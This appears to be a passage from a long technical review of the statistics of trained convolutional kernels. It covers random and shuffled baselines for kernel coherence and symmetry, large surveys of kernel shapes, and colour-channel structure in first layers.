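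The thesis also reports that the skew towards antisymmetry grows with kernel size, but this too depends on how symmetry is defined. Under the full symmetry of the square, a 7 by 7 kernel has 10 symmetric dimensions and 39 others, so the mean β² rises to 0.80. Under half-turn symmetry, it has 25 symmetric dimensions and 24 others, and the mean is 0.49.

These means, unlike the exact Beta distribution, do not require Gaussian weights. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) includes a short proof that each coordinate of a random unit vector in $D$ dimensions has a mean square of $1/D$ if reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution unchanged. Independent uniform weights meet that condition, so their mean β² is also 2/3 or 4/9.

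The Beta distribution also shows how unusual a particular kernel is. Shukla and Toews give the example of a kernel containing the numbers 1 to 9. The sum of its squared weights splits into 245 and 40, so its β² is 0.14, and only about 0.6 percent of random kernels have a β² that low. This is because nine positive weights have a large DC component, whereas random weights mostly cancel.

Counting dimensions also gives the expected share for any other component of a kernel. By chance, the DC component should hold one ninth of the squared weights and the gradient component two ninths, one third in total. Frija-Altarac measured freshly initialised VGG16 kernels and found the squared weights spread evenly over the nine cosine patterns, as expected.

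### Coherence among random gradients

Suppose a filter has $C$ kernels whose gradients all have length 1 and point at independent random angles. Its coherence is the length of the average doubled-angle vector:

$$\text{coherence}=\Big|\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{2i\theta_k}\Big|$$

Squaring this length gives $C^2$ products, one for each ordered pair of kernels, all divided by $C^2$. Each of the $C$ pairs that match a kernel with itself contributes 1, while pairs of different kernels contribute 0 on average because their angles are unrelated. The mean square is therefore $C/C^2=1/C$, and the root-mean-square coherence is $1/\sqrt C$, or 0.58 for 3 channels, 0.125 for 64 and 0.044 for 512.

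The same bias arises when neuroscientists measure how consistent the phase difference between two brain signals is, because their measure is also the length of an average of unit vectors. *Three distinct gamma oscillatory networks within cortical columns*, a study of macaque visual cortex, subtracts the mean length expected from random phases, $\sqrt\pi/(2\sqrt N)$ for $N$ trials. This is about 11 percent below the root-mean-square value.

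For filters, $1/\sqrt C$ is a minimum, because real gradients have unequal lengths. If the lengths $r_k$ stay fixed and only the angles are random, the root-mean-square coherence is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^4}}{\sum_k r_k^2}$$

This value equals $1/\sqrt C$ when all the gradients have the same length and is larger otherwise. For a filter with one gradient of length 10 and ten of length 1, it is 0.91. Anyone can compute it from a trained filter's gradients.

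Gaussian weights produce unequal lengths too, and for them the whole distribution has a simple form. The matrix of summed squares and products follows a Wishart distribution, the standard description of such matrices for Gaussian samples. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) sets out the joint distribution of its eigenvalues. For a 2 by 2 matrix with no preferred direction, integrating that distribution gives

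$$P(\text{coherence}>t)=(1-t^2)^{(C-1)/2}$$

and a root-mean-square coherence of $\sqrt{2/(C+1)}$.

| Kernels in the filter | Root mean square, equal lengths | Root mean square, Gaussian weights | Level that 5% of random Gaussian filters exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A coherence of 0.5 would therefore be ordinary in a filter with three kernels but remarkable in one with 512. In an untrained first layer with 64 filters, like that of VGG16, about 12 filters would score above 0.9 by chance. Subtracting the mean gradient, as the formula in the thesis does, removes one degree of freedom, so $C-1$ replaces $C$. The expected number of filters above 0.9 then rises to about 28, or 44 percent of the layer. A few well-aligned examples from a first layer are therefore no evidence of training. Evidence would have to come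 from the number of filters that score highly, or from a measure that uses all the weights.

The bias also distorts comparisons between layers. *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* handles the equivalent problem by excluding cells with fewer than 50 spikes and then drawing equal numbers of spikes from the two conditions. For filters, one could draw three kernels at random from each deep filter before comparing it with a first-layer filter. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* corrects the squared score instead. Applied to coherence $c$, its formula is

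$$c^2_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{C\,c^2-1}{C-1}$$

which averages zero for equal-length gradients at random angles. A coherence of 0.9 has a square of 0.81, which the correction lowers to 0.72 for three kernels and leaves almost unchanged for 512. The formula does not remove the extra bias from unequal lengths, so the gradients need scaling to unit length first.

### Cosine similarity and the first principal component

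Cosine similarity averages zero for random kernels, because a random kernel and its negative are equally likely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses this argument to set a baseline for language-model layers. Individual similarities still vary around zero, with variance $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of weights in a kernel. The root-mean-square similarity is therefore 1/3 for 3 by 3 kernels but only 1/7 for the 7 by 7 kernels in ResNet50's first layer, so a given correlation between the larger kernels is much stronger evidence of more than chance alignment. Subtracting each kernel's mean removes one dimension and raises the 3 by 3 value slightly, to 0.35.

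*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution for any number of dimensions. With nine dimensions, the density is proportional to $(1-z^2)^3$, so about 14 percent of random pairs have a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5, and 5 percent lie beyond ±0.63. The paper counts a similarity as significant if it is more than three standard deviations from zero, which is sensible for the long vectors it studies. For 3 by 3 kernels, three standard deviations equal 1, so even two identical kernels would not count as significantly similar.

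This baseline remains after averaging over a filter's pairs if the similarities are squared first. For unrelated kernels, the average square is 1/9, or 0.11, and the average absolute value is 0.27. A deep filter has so many pairs that chance alone should give averages very close to these figures, so even a modest excess would be evidence of alignment.

The baseline is less obvious for the share of variance that the first principal component explains. With an unlimited supply of random 3 by 3 kernels, each of the nine components would explain 11 percent. With a limited number, the first component is whichever direction happens to vary most in the sample, so it always explains more than 11 percent. *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (2012) describes the largest eigenvalue as a natural test of whether data vary equally in all directions, and examines a standard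 approximation to its distribution. That approximation gives a share of about 17 percent for a filter with 128 random kernels and about 14 percent for one with 512. For three random kernels with their mean subtracted, the average share is 70 percent.

Haase and Amthor did not compare their results with these chance levels. Their average of about 50 percent is roughly three times the chance level for a filter with 128 kernels, the size they illustrate. First-layer filters have a higher chance level, but they make up too little of each network to account for the gap. The excess shows that trained kernels vary mainly along one pattern, but not that each filter has its own pattern, because all the filters in a layer might share one.

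### When the whole layer leans one way

If every kernel's gradient in a layer is drawn independently from the same distribution, with four times as much variance vertically as horizontally, every filter with 512 kernels will have a vertical axis and a coherence of about (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. The random baseline is 0.06, so each filter appears strongly organised, even though shuffling the kernels among filters would not change the result.

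A shuffled baseline can detect this problem. It pools the trained kernels of a layer, reassigns them at random to filters of the original size, and repeats the measurement. In the imaginary layer, the shuffled filters would also score about 0.6. If instead half of a layer's filters contained only vertical gradients and the other half only horizontal ones, all equally long, each real filter would have a coherence of 1, but the shuffled filters would score about 0.04 because each would contain a mixture. Only the second layer has kernels that agree more within a filter than across the layer.

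One shuffle is not enough, since its result also varies by chance. *Frequency-specific coupling in fronto-parieto-occipital cortical circuits underlie active tactile discrimination*, a study of brain recordings during a touch task, shuffled the trials of one signal 100 times and averaged the results. The same procedure takes little compute for stored weights, because it requires no images or retraining.

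Networks do develop layer-wide structure of this kind. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) studied large depthwise filters, which have only one kernel each. It drew random filters from a structured distribution instead of the usual unstructured one. In many cases the networks performed nearly as well, or better, when those filters stayed fixed during training. Trained kernels can therefore differ greatly from newly initialized ones for reasons unrelated to their grouping into filters.

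This confound affects Frija-Altarac's thesis, which compares trained filters with freshly initialised ones but not with filters whose kernels have been shuffled across the layer. Frija-Altarac notes that the strongest filters in the deep layers of both VGG16 and ResNet50 are vertical. For those layers, the plots are good evidence that training created a preferred axis, but they don't show whether kernels in the same filter agree more closely than kernels drawn from the whole layer.

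Filters differ in overall magnitude, so shuffling kernels among them creates filters with more unequal gradients than the real ones, which inflates the chance score. Scaling every filter to the same magnitude beforehand avoids this. If a study reports only the strongest filters, it should select the strongest shuffled filters by the same rule. All the kernels that read a given input channel may also share a preferred axis. Shuffling only among those kernels preserves that preference, so it gives a stricter test of agreement within filters.

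Sampling new weights from a fitted distribution can replace shuffling, but only if the distribution describes single kernels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) replaced a pre-trained layer with filters sampled from a distribution with the same covariance matrix, and the network kept the full benefit of pre-training. That matrix describes whole filters, so the samples keep any correlations among a filter's kernels. A baseline sampled this way would therefore include the alignment it is meant to test for.

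A shuffled baseline can also hide real agreement. If every kernel in a layer is perfectly vertical, real and shuffled filters both have a coherence of 1. The kernels in each filter do agree, but no more than kernels taken from different filters in the same layer.

### Which claim needs which baseline

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Training changed the kernels, for example by making them more symmetric | Random baseline, with the same kernel size and definition of symmetry |
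| A layer prefers one axis | Random baseline for the axes of all its filters |
| Kernels within a filter agree more than kernels across the layer | Shuffled baseline |
| They agree beyond the preferences of their input channels | Shuffling separately within each input channel |
| A filter's channels are mostly aligned, or divide into aligned and opposed groups in a special way | Random sign flips that keep every kernel's axis |
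| Filters match the kernels that read their output in the next layer | Shuffling which filter feeds which kernels |

The V-test, which checks for clustering around a direction chosen in advance, can test whether a whole layer prefers a particular orientation. *Gastruloids reveal alternative morphogenetic routes for body-axis elongation with distinct cytoskeletal dependencies* uses it on doubled angles to test whether cells tend to divide along or across the long axis of a growing tissue. In a network, the test should count each filter once, because treating 512 kernels from one filter as independent observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence if those kernels share an axis.

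Coherence doesn't depend on sign, so signs have to be compared with chance separately. If three kernels share an axis and a coin toss sets the sign of each, all three point the same way in a quarter of filters. With 512 kernels, coin tosses put about 256 on each side, usually within 11 or so. Once the kernels in a deep filter share an axis, chance therefore predicts a nearly even split between aligned and opposed channels. Only a clearly uneven split, or a consistent rule for which channels fall on which side, would need further explanation.

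## How do single trained kernels differ from random ones?

Neither Frija-Altarac nor Haase and Amthor computed a shuffled baseline, so their results don't show how much of the agreement among kernels in a filter arises merely because most kernels in the layer look alike. The best evidence on this question is the statistics of single kernels, which several groups have measured on a much larger scale.

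### Smoother than chance

Frija-Altarac found that the DC component and the two gradient components together hold 79 percent of the energy (the sum of the squared weights) in trained VGG16 kernels and 62 percent in ResNet50 kernels, compared with a third in random ones. These figures are averages over every kernel in all the 3 by 3 layers, and individual layers give similar results. Most of the thesis's other results cover only the strongest kernels.

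Schneider (2020), in *Correlated Initialization for Correlated Data*, reached a similar result using correlations between the weights at different positions in a kernel instead of cosines. In a freshly initialised kernel, these correlations are zero. In a trained ResNet50, the correlation is clearly positive for adjacent weights, falls as the distance between weights grows, and rises from earlier to later layers. VGG-16 and three other ImageNet networks gave similar results.

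The two findings are closely linked. If all nine weights have a mean of zero and the same variance, the DC component's expected share of the energy is

$$\frac{1+8\bar r}{9}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation over the 36 pairs of positions. With no correlation, this is the one ninth expected by chance. The gradient share grows when neighbouring weights correlate more strongly than distant ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.4 for weights side by side, 0.3 for diagonal neighbours, 0.1 for weights two steps apart in a row or column, 0.05 for weights a knight's move apart, and 0 for opposite corners. The DC component then holds 31 percent of the energy and the gradients 32 percent, or 63 percent in total. A moderate correlation between neighbours would therefore be enough to produce the ResNet50 figure, so the two results are largely the same evidence in different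 forms.

Schneider points out that training changes each weight in proportion to the input value beneath it. Neighbouring values in a channel are usually similar, so neighbouring weights receive similar updates. Schneider also credits weight decay for the similarity between neighbouring weights, because it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step and so takes more from large weights in absolute terms. This argument is incomplete, since scaling all the weights equally does not change their correlation. But weight decay does gradually erase the random starting values, which would leave the smoother part that training added.

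### From antisymmetric to symmetric

A smooth kernel blurs if its DC component dominates and detects edges if its gradient dominates. To separate the two cases, Frija-Altarac classes kernels with β² of 0.25 or less as symmetric and those with β² of 0.75 or more as antisymmetric. By these cut-offs, the early layers of both VGG16 and ResNet50 are mostly antisymmetric and the deeper layers mostly symmetric. Frija-Altarac suggests that ResNet50's skip connections may explain why the networks differ in detail, but did not test this.

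By these cut-offs, about 40 percent of random kernels are antisymmetric and only 3 percent are symmetric. So if half the kernels in an early layer were antisymmetric, that would be a quarter more than expected by chance, while if half the kernels in a deep layer were symmetric, that would be about 17 times the number expected by chance.

Counting only the largest 10 percent of channels in the largest 10 percent of filters does not affect the random baseline. When weights are Gaussian, a kernel's overall strength is independent of its shape, so the strongest random kernels have the same distribution of β² as the rest. The selection could, however, exaggerate the trained kernels' shift towards symmetry if deep kernels with a large DC component also tend to be the strongest. Schneider's correlations, which do not rely on this selection, also rise with depth, and stronger correlations favour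 the DC component. The trend is therefore probably real, but its size among ordinary kernels is unknown.

### A symmetric average of oriented kernels

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, measured symmetry in a different way. They averaged all the kernels in a layer, across both filters and input channels, to obtain one mean kernel per layer. They then scaled it to unit length and compared the result, $\hat K$, with its seven rotated and reflected copies:

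$$S=1-\frac{1}{14}\sum_{T}\big\lVert T(\hat K)-\hat K\big\rVert$$

The score is 1 if no rotation or reflection changes the mean kernel. Kernels without full symmetry still score well above 0. For example, the vertical-edge detector $E$ scores 0.31, and random 3 by 3 kernels average about 0.41.

VGG-16 showed no consistent symmetry before training. After training on ImageNet, both VGG-16 and Inception-V3 had lower symmetry scores in the first layer than in the rest, and the scores tended to rise with depth, especially in VGG networks. Classifiers trained on two other photo datasets, CIFAR and Places365, also had high scores. A VGG-16 trained to count heads in an image did not, so the symmetry depends partly on the task. Alsallakh and colleagues also noticed that the symmetry weakened when they drastically reduced a network's capacity.

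Asymmetric kernels can have a symmetric mean because opposed kernels cancel. For example, if half the kernels in a layer are $E$ with 0.1 added to every weight, and the other half are $-E$ with 0.1 added, then every kernel is a strong edge detector with a β² of 0.985. But the edges cancel in the average, leaving 0.1 in every position and a perfect symmetry score of 1. Scaling the mean to unit length also hides how weak it is compared with the individual kernels.

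Gradients can also cancel without kernels coming in opposed pairs. If the gradients of the 262,144 kernels in a late layer of VGG16 all had length 1 and pointed in independent random directions, the mean gradient would have a length of about 1/512. A mean DC component of 0.02 would then make the mean kernel 99 percent symmetric. A high score therefore shows only that no gradient direction predominates across the layer. Bipolar filters and filters with unrelated kernels can both produce a high score, and so can a layer full of vertical gradients if as many point up as down.

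Training programs often mirror images at random so that the network sees objects facing both ways. This probably contributes to the balance between left and right, since Alsallakh and colleagues found that mirroring makes the mean kernels more symmetric.

Some ResNet layers are exceptions. In ResNet-18, the score drops sharply at two layers with a stride of 2, where the kernel moves two pixels at a time and halves the resolution. Alsallakh and other colleagues traced the cause to the image border in 2021. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a frame of zeros so that the kernel can be centred on the outermost pixels. On a map 56 pixels wide, numbered 0 to 55, the centre of a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2 lands on pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on to 54. The kernel overlaps the zeros on the left at its first position, but at its last it reaches only pixel 55 and misses the zeros on the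 right. The same happens vertically, so during training the weights adapt to zeros that the kernel meets only on the left and at the top.

With a map 57 pixels wide, the last centre is on pixel 56, and the kernel overlaps the zero padding at both edges. Training ResNet-50 on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224 gives odd widths at all the affected layers and largely restores the symmetry. VGG networks avoid the problem because they reduce resolution with pooling, which has no weights.

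Alsallakh and colleagues also changed the padding in a network that labels every pixel and has a ResNet-50 backbone. The share of pixels that kept their label when the image was mirrored rose from 91.4 to 93.6 percent. A gradient in a strided layer may therefore come from the image border rather than from what the network detects.

### What 1.4 billion kernels have in common

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the largest survey of single kernels, with 1,464,797,156 kernels of 3 by 3 weights from 647 publicly available networks. The networks span 11 kinds of task and 71 training datasets, although 355 are ImageNet classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape mattered, and applied principal component analysis to the pooled kernels.

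| Kernels | Variance in first component | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 40% | 70% |
| Networks trained on images of fractals | 53% | 75% |
| First convolutional layers | 26% | 53% |
| GAN discriminators | 13% | 39% |
| Random kernels | 11% | 33% |

GAN discriminators are networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. Their kernels look almost random, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by the end of successful training these networks can no longer tell the two apart.

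Haase and Amthor found that the main pattern within a filter explains about 50 percent of the variance on average. Much of that may reflect what trained kernels have in common everywhere, with only a small part specific to each filter. A single pattern already explains 40 percent of the variance across hundreds of unrelated networks, so a filter filled with kernels from all over its layer might score nearly as high as a real one. The comparison is rough because the networks and the scaling differ.

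Gavrikov and Keuper compared groups of kernels by making histograms of how much of each component the kernels contained. They then measured how far the groups' histograms diverged, giving more weight to components that explained more variance. Kernels from classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation networks were similar, partly because many of the networks for tasks other than classification also contain a classifier. The type of image made little difference, except for medical scans, where many layers had degenerate kernels. Retraining a small ResNet from different random starting weights gave nearly identical distributions.

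Depth had a modest effect. Layers differed more the farther apart they were, and the last tenth of the network differed most from the rest. Among classifiers, the first and last layers also varied most from one network to another. The thesis found a stronger depth effect for β², but the survey pools very different networks and includes weak kernels, which the thesis leaves out.

Gavrikov and Keuper use two layer-wide measures to identify degenerate kernels. Sparsity is the share of kernels whose weights are all close to zero, so that they contribute almost nothing. It averages 12 percent, but more than half of the layers have under 1 percent and about a tenth have over 50 percent. The other measure is the entropy of the variance shares $\hat a_i$ of the nine principal components:

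$$H=-\sum_i \hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i$$

$H$ is 0 when every kernel in a layer is a scaled copy of one pattern, and about 0.95 when all nine components explain equal variance, as in a large random layer. Gavrikov and Keuper use simulated random layers to set a cut-off above which they call a trained layer random. They found no general cut-off for excessive sparsity or similarity and recommend judging each case separately. These measures also do not directly test whether kernels are useful. That would require removing the kernels and measuring the loss of accuracy.

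Average entropy falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. Entropy would be 0.5, for example, if one pattern explained 73 percent of the variance and the other eight shared the rest equally. In networks much too large for their task, such as big classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's small images, the entropy of deep layers falls almost to 0. The risk of mistaking a layer-wide pattern for agreement within filters is therefore greatest in deep layers.

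ImageNet classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs have higher entropy at every depth and almost no near-zero kernels in their deeper layers.

### Recurring shapes in depthwise kernels

Larger kernels can take more distinct shapes, and many newer convolutional networks use them in depthwise layers, where each filter has a single kernel. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) sorted depthwise kernels by shape using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, in this case to a single number, and then reconstructs it. They subtracted each kernel's mean, trained the autoencoder on more than a million kernels of each size, and labelled the shapes that appeared as the number ran from 0 to 1.

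The most common shape among trained kernels is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow peak minus a wider one, which gives a positive centre with a slightly negative surround. The inverted version is also common. Other kernels look like crosses or like the first derivative of the peak, positive on one side and negative on the other. Second derivatives are rarer. Babaiee and colleagues counted a 7 by 7 kernel as classified if its cosine similarity to one of the reconstructed shapes was above 0.7. For random kernels of that size, this threshold is almost five standard deviations from zero. They classified 97 percent of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, a depthwise network from 2023, and 81 percent in a small HorNet, but only 57 percent in a ConvMixer with noisier weights.

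In ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, derivative shapes, which are the most clearly directional, become less common with depth, and crosses become more common. Nearly all the classified kernels in the last layer are crosses. VGG16 and ResNet50 show a comparable shift towards symmetry, but they start from mostly antisymmetric kernels, whereas the symmetric difference of Gaussians already dominates ConvNeXtV2's early layers. Crosses are much rarer in EfficientNet-B4, which has 5 by 5 kernels.

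The energy and correlation measurements show that ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet have structure, but smoothness across nine weights is hard to see. Babaiee and colleagues saw no pattern in random samples of these kernels. The autoencoder also fitted 3 by 3 kernels poorly, but a simpler clustering method found the same centred and derivative-like shapes in MobileNetV3's 3 by 3 depthwise kernels.

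Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues then tested, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, whether these kernels depend on the data or on their place in the network. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9 percent accuracy, the same as one trained normally. Shuffling the copied kernels across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2 percent, and repeating the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network did not lower it. In this network at least, the change in kernel shape with depth makes little difference to accuracy.

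The number of shapes can be very small. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, started with 50 shapes from an autoencoder and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal harmed ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's performance least. A second round with variations on the remaining shapes left eight. They then replaced every depthwise kernel $f$ in several trained networks with the closest match of the form $a f'+b$, where $f'$ is one of the eight shapes. Since $a$ can be negative, a shape and its inverse count as one. They also trained networks from scratch with the eight shapes frozen.

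| ImageNet accuracy | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of depthwise kernels | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original network | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Kernels replaced with the eight shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| Kernels replaced with eight random shapes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Trained with the eight shapes frozen | 82.7% | not reported | 81.8% |

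In the frozen networks, the 1 by 1 layer after each depthwise layer supplies the multiplier $a$, including its sign. Many channels must share a shape, and the 1 by 1 weights determine whether their contributions add or subtract. Any division into aligned and opposed channels would therefore be in those weights, not in the kernels.

Six of the eight shapes are directional. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, modelled all eight as simple operations on a Gaussian blur. Four are very fine first derivatives centred about half a pixel off the middle of the grid, and two are broader, centred first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. The other two are a sharpening kernel and a small blur. A ConvNeXtV2 Tiny that used these idealised versions was almost as accurate as one with learned kernels.

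The random shapes in the table are a weak control, because they are not smooth. A fairer comparison would use random kernels with the same smoothness as trained ones. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* provides a formula for generating them, based on the covariances in trained depthwise kernels. Write $p$ and $q$ for two positions measured from the centre of the kernel, and $Z(r)=e^{-|r|^2/2\sigma}$ for a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the centre. The formula then simplifies to

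$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_p,w_q)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(Z(p)+Z(q)\big)\,Z(p-q)-Z(p)\,Z(q)\Big]$$

The first term makes nearby weights similar, especially around the centre. The second lowers the covariance between any two weights near the centre, which introduces contrast. With $\sigma=\pi/2$, the value in the paper's illustration, the central weight has a correlation of about 0.55 with each of its four nearest neighbours. Two of those neighbours on opposite sides of the centre have a correlation of −0.13. Kernels drawn from this distribution therefore tend to be smooth, and many are high on one side of the centre and low on the other.

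The paper's method increases $\sigma$ with depth because trained kernels are concentrated near the centre in early layers and more spread out in later ones. Covariances measured in one network also helped initialise networks of different width and depth, though 3 by 3 kernels had little structure to transfer. Frozen kernels drawn from such distributions often work nearly as well as trained ones, so much of the benefit of the eight shapes may come from being smooth and concentrated near the centre, properties that many other sets of kernels would also have.

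## How do the colour channels relate in the first layer?

Depthwise filters have only one kernel each, so they can't show how kernels combine. The first layer of an ordinary colour network is the simplest place to see this, because each filter there has three kernels, one each for red, green and blue.

### What each combination detects

Suppose the three kernels are copies of one pattern $K$, multiplied by the numbers $a_R$, $a_G$ and $a_B$. This is Haase and Amthor's blueprint with three multipliers. The filter's sum then simplifies to

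$$\sum_c (a_c K)\star X_c = K\star\big(a_R X_R+a_G X_G+a_B X_B\big)$$

In effect, the filter mixes the three colours into one map and applies the pattern $K$ to it. The pattern determines the shape the filter detects, and the three numbers determine the colour. If the numbers add up to zero, every shade of grey mixes to zero, so the filter's kernels contribute nothing in a black-and-white photograph.

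The table below uses the edge detector $E$ and the blurring kernel $B$ from earlier. In the edge patches, the left column has the first colour, the right column has the second, and the middle column is halfway between them. The responses are the values before rectification.

| Red, green and blue kernels | Edge, black to white | Edge, blue to yellow | All white | All yellow | All blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
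| $E,\ E,\ E$ | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $E,\ E,\ -2E$ | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B,\ B,\ B$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $B,\ B,\ -2B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The first filter, with three aligned kernels, detects grey edges. It also responds weakly to the blue-yellow edge, because yellow is bright in two channels and blue in only one. The second filter has an opposed blue kernel and detects only colour edges. Its blue kernel has to be twice as strong as each of the other two to cancel them on a grey edge. When the blue kernel was only $-E$, as in the earlier example, the filter still gave 3 on the step from black to white.

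The third filter measures brightness. The fourth detects yellow blobs, since rectification turns its response of −2 to blue into 0. These two filters would look the same in a gradient plot without the DC axis.

### The plots for VGG16 and ResNet50

Frija-Altarac plotted every first-layer kernel of VGG16 (3 by 3) and ResNet50 (7 by 7) at random initialisation and after training on ImageNet. The random kernels show no particular structure. After training, filters tend to have either a strong gradient or strongly symmetric kernels. This matches the edge and blob detectors that researchers have long seen in first layers. The thesis cites Chowers and Weiss (2023), among others, for these detectors.

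In filters with a strong gradient, the three kernels usually point the same way, so a colour picture of the weights looks grey. Occasionally one channel opposes the others, which appears among ResNet50's five strongest filters as a gradient between yellow and blue. Frija-Altarac describes the symmetric filters as sparse and coloured, presumably because one or two of the three kernels hold most of the weight.

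All of this evidence consists of scatter plots and pictures of filters, without a score or a count. That matters more here than in deeper layers, because three kernels with gradients of equal length have a typical coherence of $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, by chance. A shared axis is therefore weak evidence, but a shared direction is stronger. Three independent random directions all fall within some arc of $w$ degrees, for $w$ up to 180, with probability

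$$3\left(\frac{w}{360}\right)^2$$

For an arc of 60 degrees, the chance is one in twelve, or about 5 filters in a layer of 64. If channels point the same way as often as the thesis suggests, trained layers should have many more such filters than that, and anyone could check by counting them in the public weights.

The lack of a shuffled baseline matters less in the first layer. Edge detectors there usually cover many orientations, so swapping kernels among them would destroy most of the agreement between colour channels.

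### AlexNet's grey and colour halves

The division between grey and coloured filters has been familiar since AlexNet, which was split across two graphics processors because one had too little memory. Each processor held 48 of the 96 first-layer filters, and the two halves exchanged no information until the third layer. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that the filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This happened in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, although the colour filters did not always form on the same processor.

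Both halves received all three colour channels, so the first layer's wiring did not force the split. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) suggests that a feedback loop could have amplified a small early imbalance towards colour in one branch. The second layer of a branch can use only the features that its own first layer supplies, and the first layer is most useful when it supplies features that the second layer already uses.

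The same split appeared in a retrained AlexNet, in other architectures whose first few layers were divided in two, and in training on Places, a collection of scene photographs. A small network with four branches split by fineness of detail as well as by colour, with one branch for fine black-and-white patterns, one for medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one for medium colour patterns and one for coarse colour patterns.

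The split also exists in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, so the two kinds tend to feed different filters in the second layer. Because absolute values discard the signs, the result shows which filters connect strongly, but not whether their contributions add or subtract.

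### Counting colour units

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, counted colour units in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers and 96 first-layer filters. For each unit they collected up to 100 image patches that activated it most strongly and averaged them, giving more weight to stronger activations. They then found the direction $v$ along which the colours in this average patch varied most, and compared it with the grey axis $b$, which runs from black to white:

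$$\alpha=\frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\frac{b\cdot v}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The index is 0 if the average patch varies only in brightness and 1 if it varies only in colour. A unit that responds equally to patches of many colours also scores low, because its patches average to grey. By this measure, 40 percent of the 96 first-layer units, or about 38, were colour selective. The share was 30 percent in the second layer and around 20 percent in deeper layers.

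Most first-layer units are therefore grey, which is consistent with the mostly aligned kernels in the thesis. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that 85 percent of InceptionV1's first-layer filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, but this figure combines the two groups.

A colour-selective unit isn't necessarily colour opponent. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, use the neuroscientific definition of opponency, under which some stimuli must raise a unit's response above a baseline and others must lower it. They criticise later work by Rafegas and Vanrell for calling units double opponent if they prefer two roughly opposite hues, since such a unit might respond to both. This objection matters most in deeper layers, because a first-layer filter is linear before rectification, so yellow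 and blue at any one position cannot both raise its response relative to grey.

Harris and colleagues used a unit's response to a black image as its baseline. They called a unit colour opponent if its response crossed the baseline as they varied the hue of a uniform image, and spatially opponent if it crossed the baseline as they varied the angle, spacing and position of grey stripes. They trained small networks with 1 to 32 filters in the second layer on CIFAR-10, and reported results from that layer onwards. When the second layer had a single filter, nearly 100 percent of its units were colour opponent. In wider layers, up to half of the units responded to hue without crossing the baseline. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent, which makes them double opponent.

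These percentages don't directly measure how often gradients are aligned or opposed, because the test uses uniform colours, and a first-layer filter's response to a uniform colour depends only on the DC components of its kernels. The colour-edge detector with kernels $E$, $E$ and $-2E$ gives 0 for every uniform colour, so the test would class it as unresponsive to hue. Yet Harris and colleagues themselves note that double-opponent cells in neuroscience are defined by a strong response to colour patterns and little or no response to uniform colour.

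The proportion of colour-opponent filters expected by chance depends on whether responses are measured before or after rectification. In a random first-layer filter, each of the three kernels is equally likely to have a positive or a negative sum. Unless all three sums have the same sign, one pure colour raises the output before rectification and another lowers it, so three quarters of random filters are colour opponent in this sense. Harris and colleagues nevertheless found no opponent units in untrained networks, probably because they judged responses after rectification. If the biases start at zero, a black image gives a response of 0, and no rectified response can fall below that.

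Their other control, which is more informative, used random Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as those in each layer of a trained network. Some units were opponent, but narrowing the second layer concentrated opponency there only in trained networks.

### Why red, green and blue usually agree

Most edges in photographs are changes in brightness. At the edge of a shadow or a pale object, red, green and blue usually change together, so the three channels of an image look similar.

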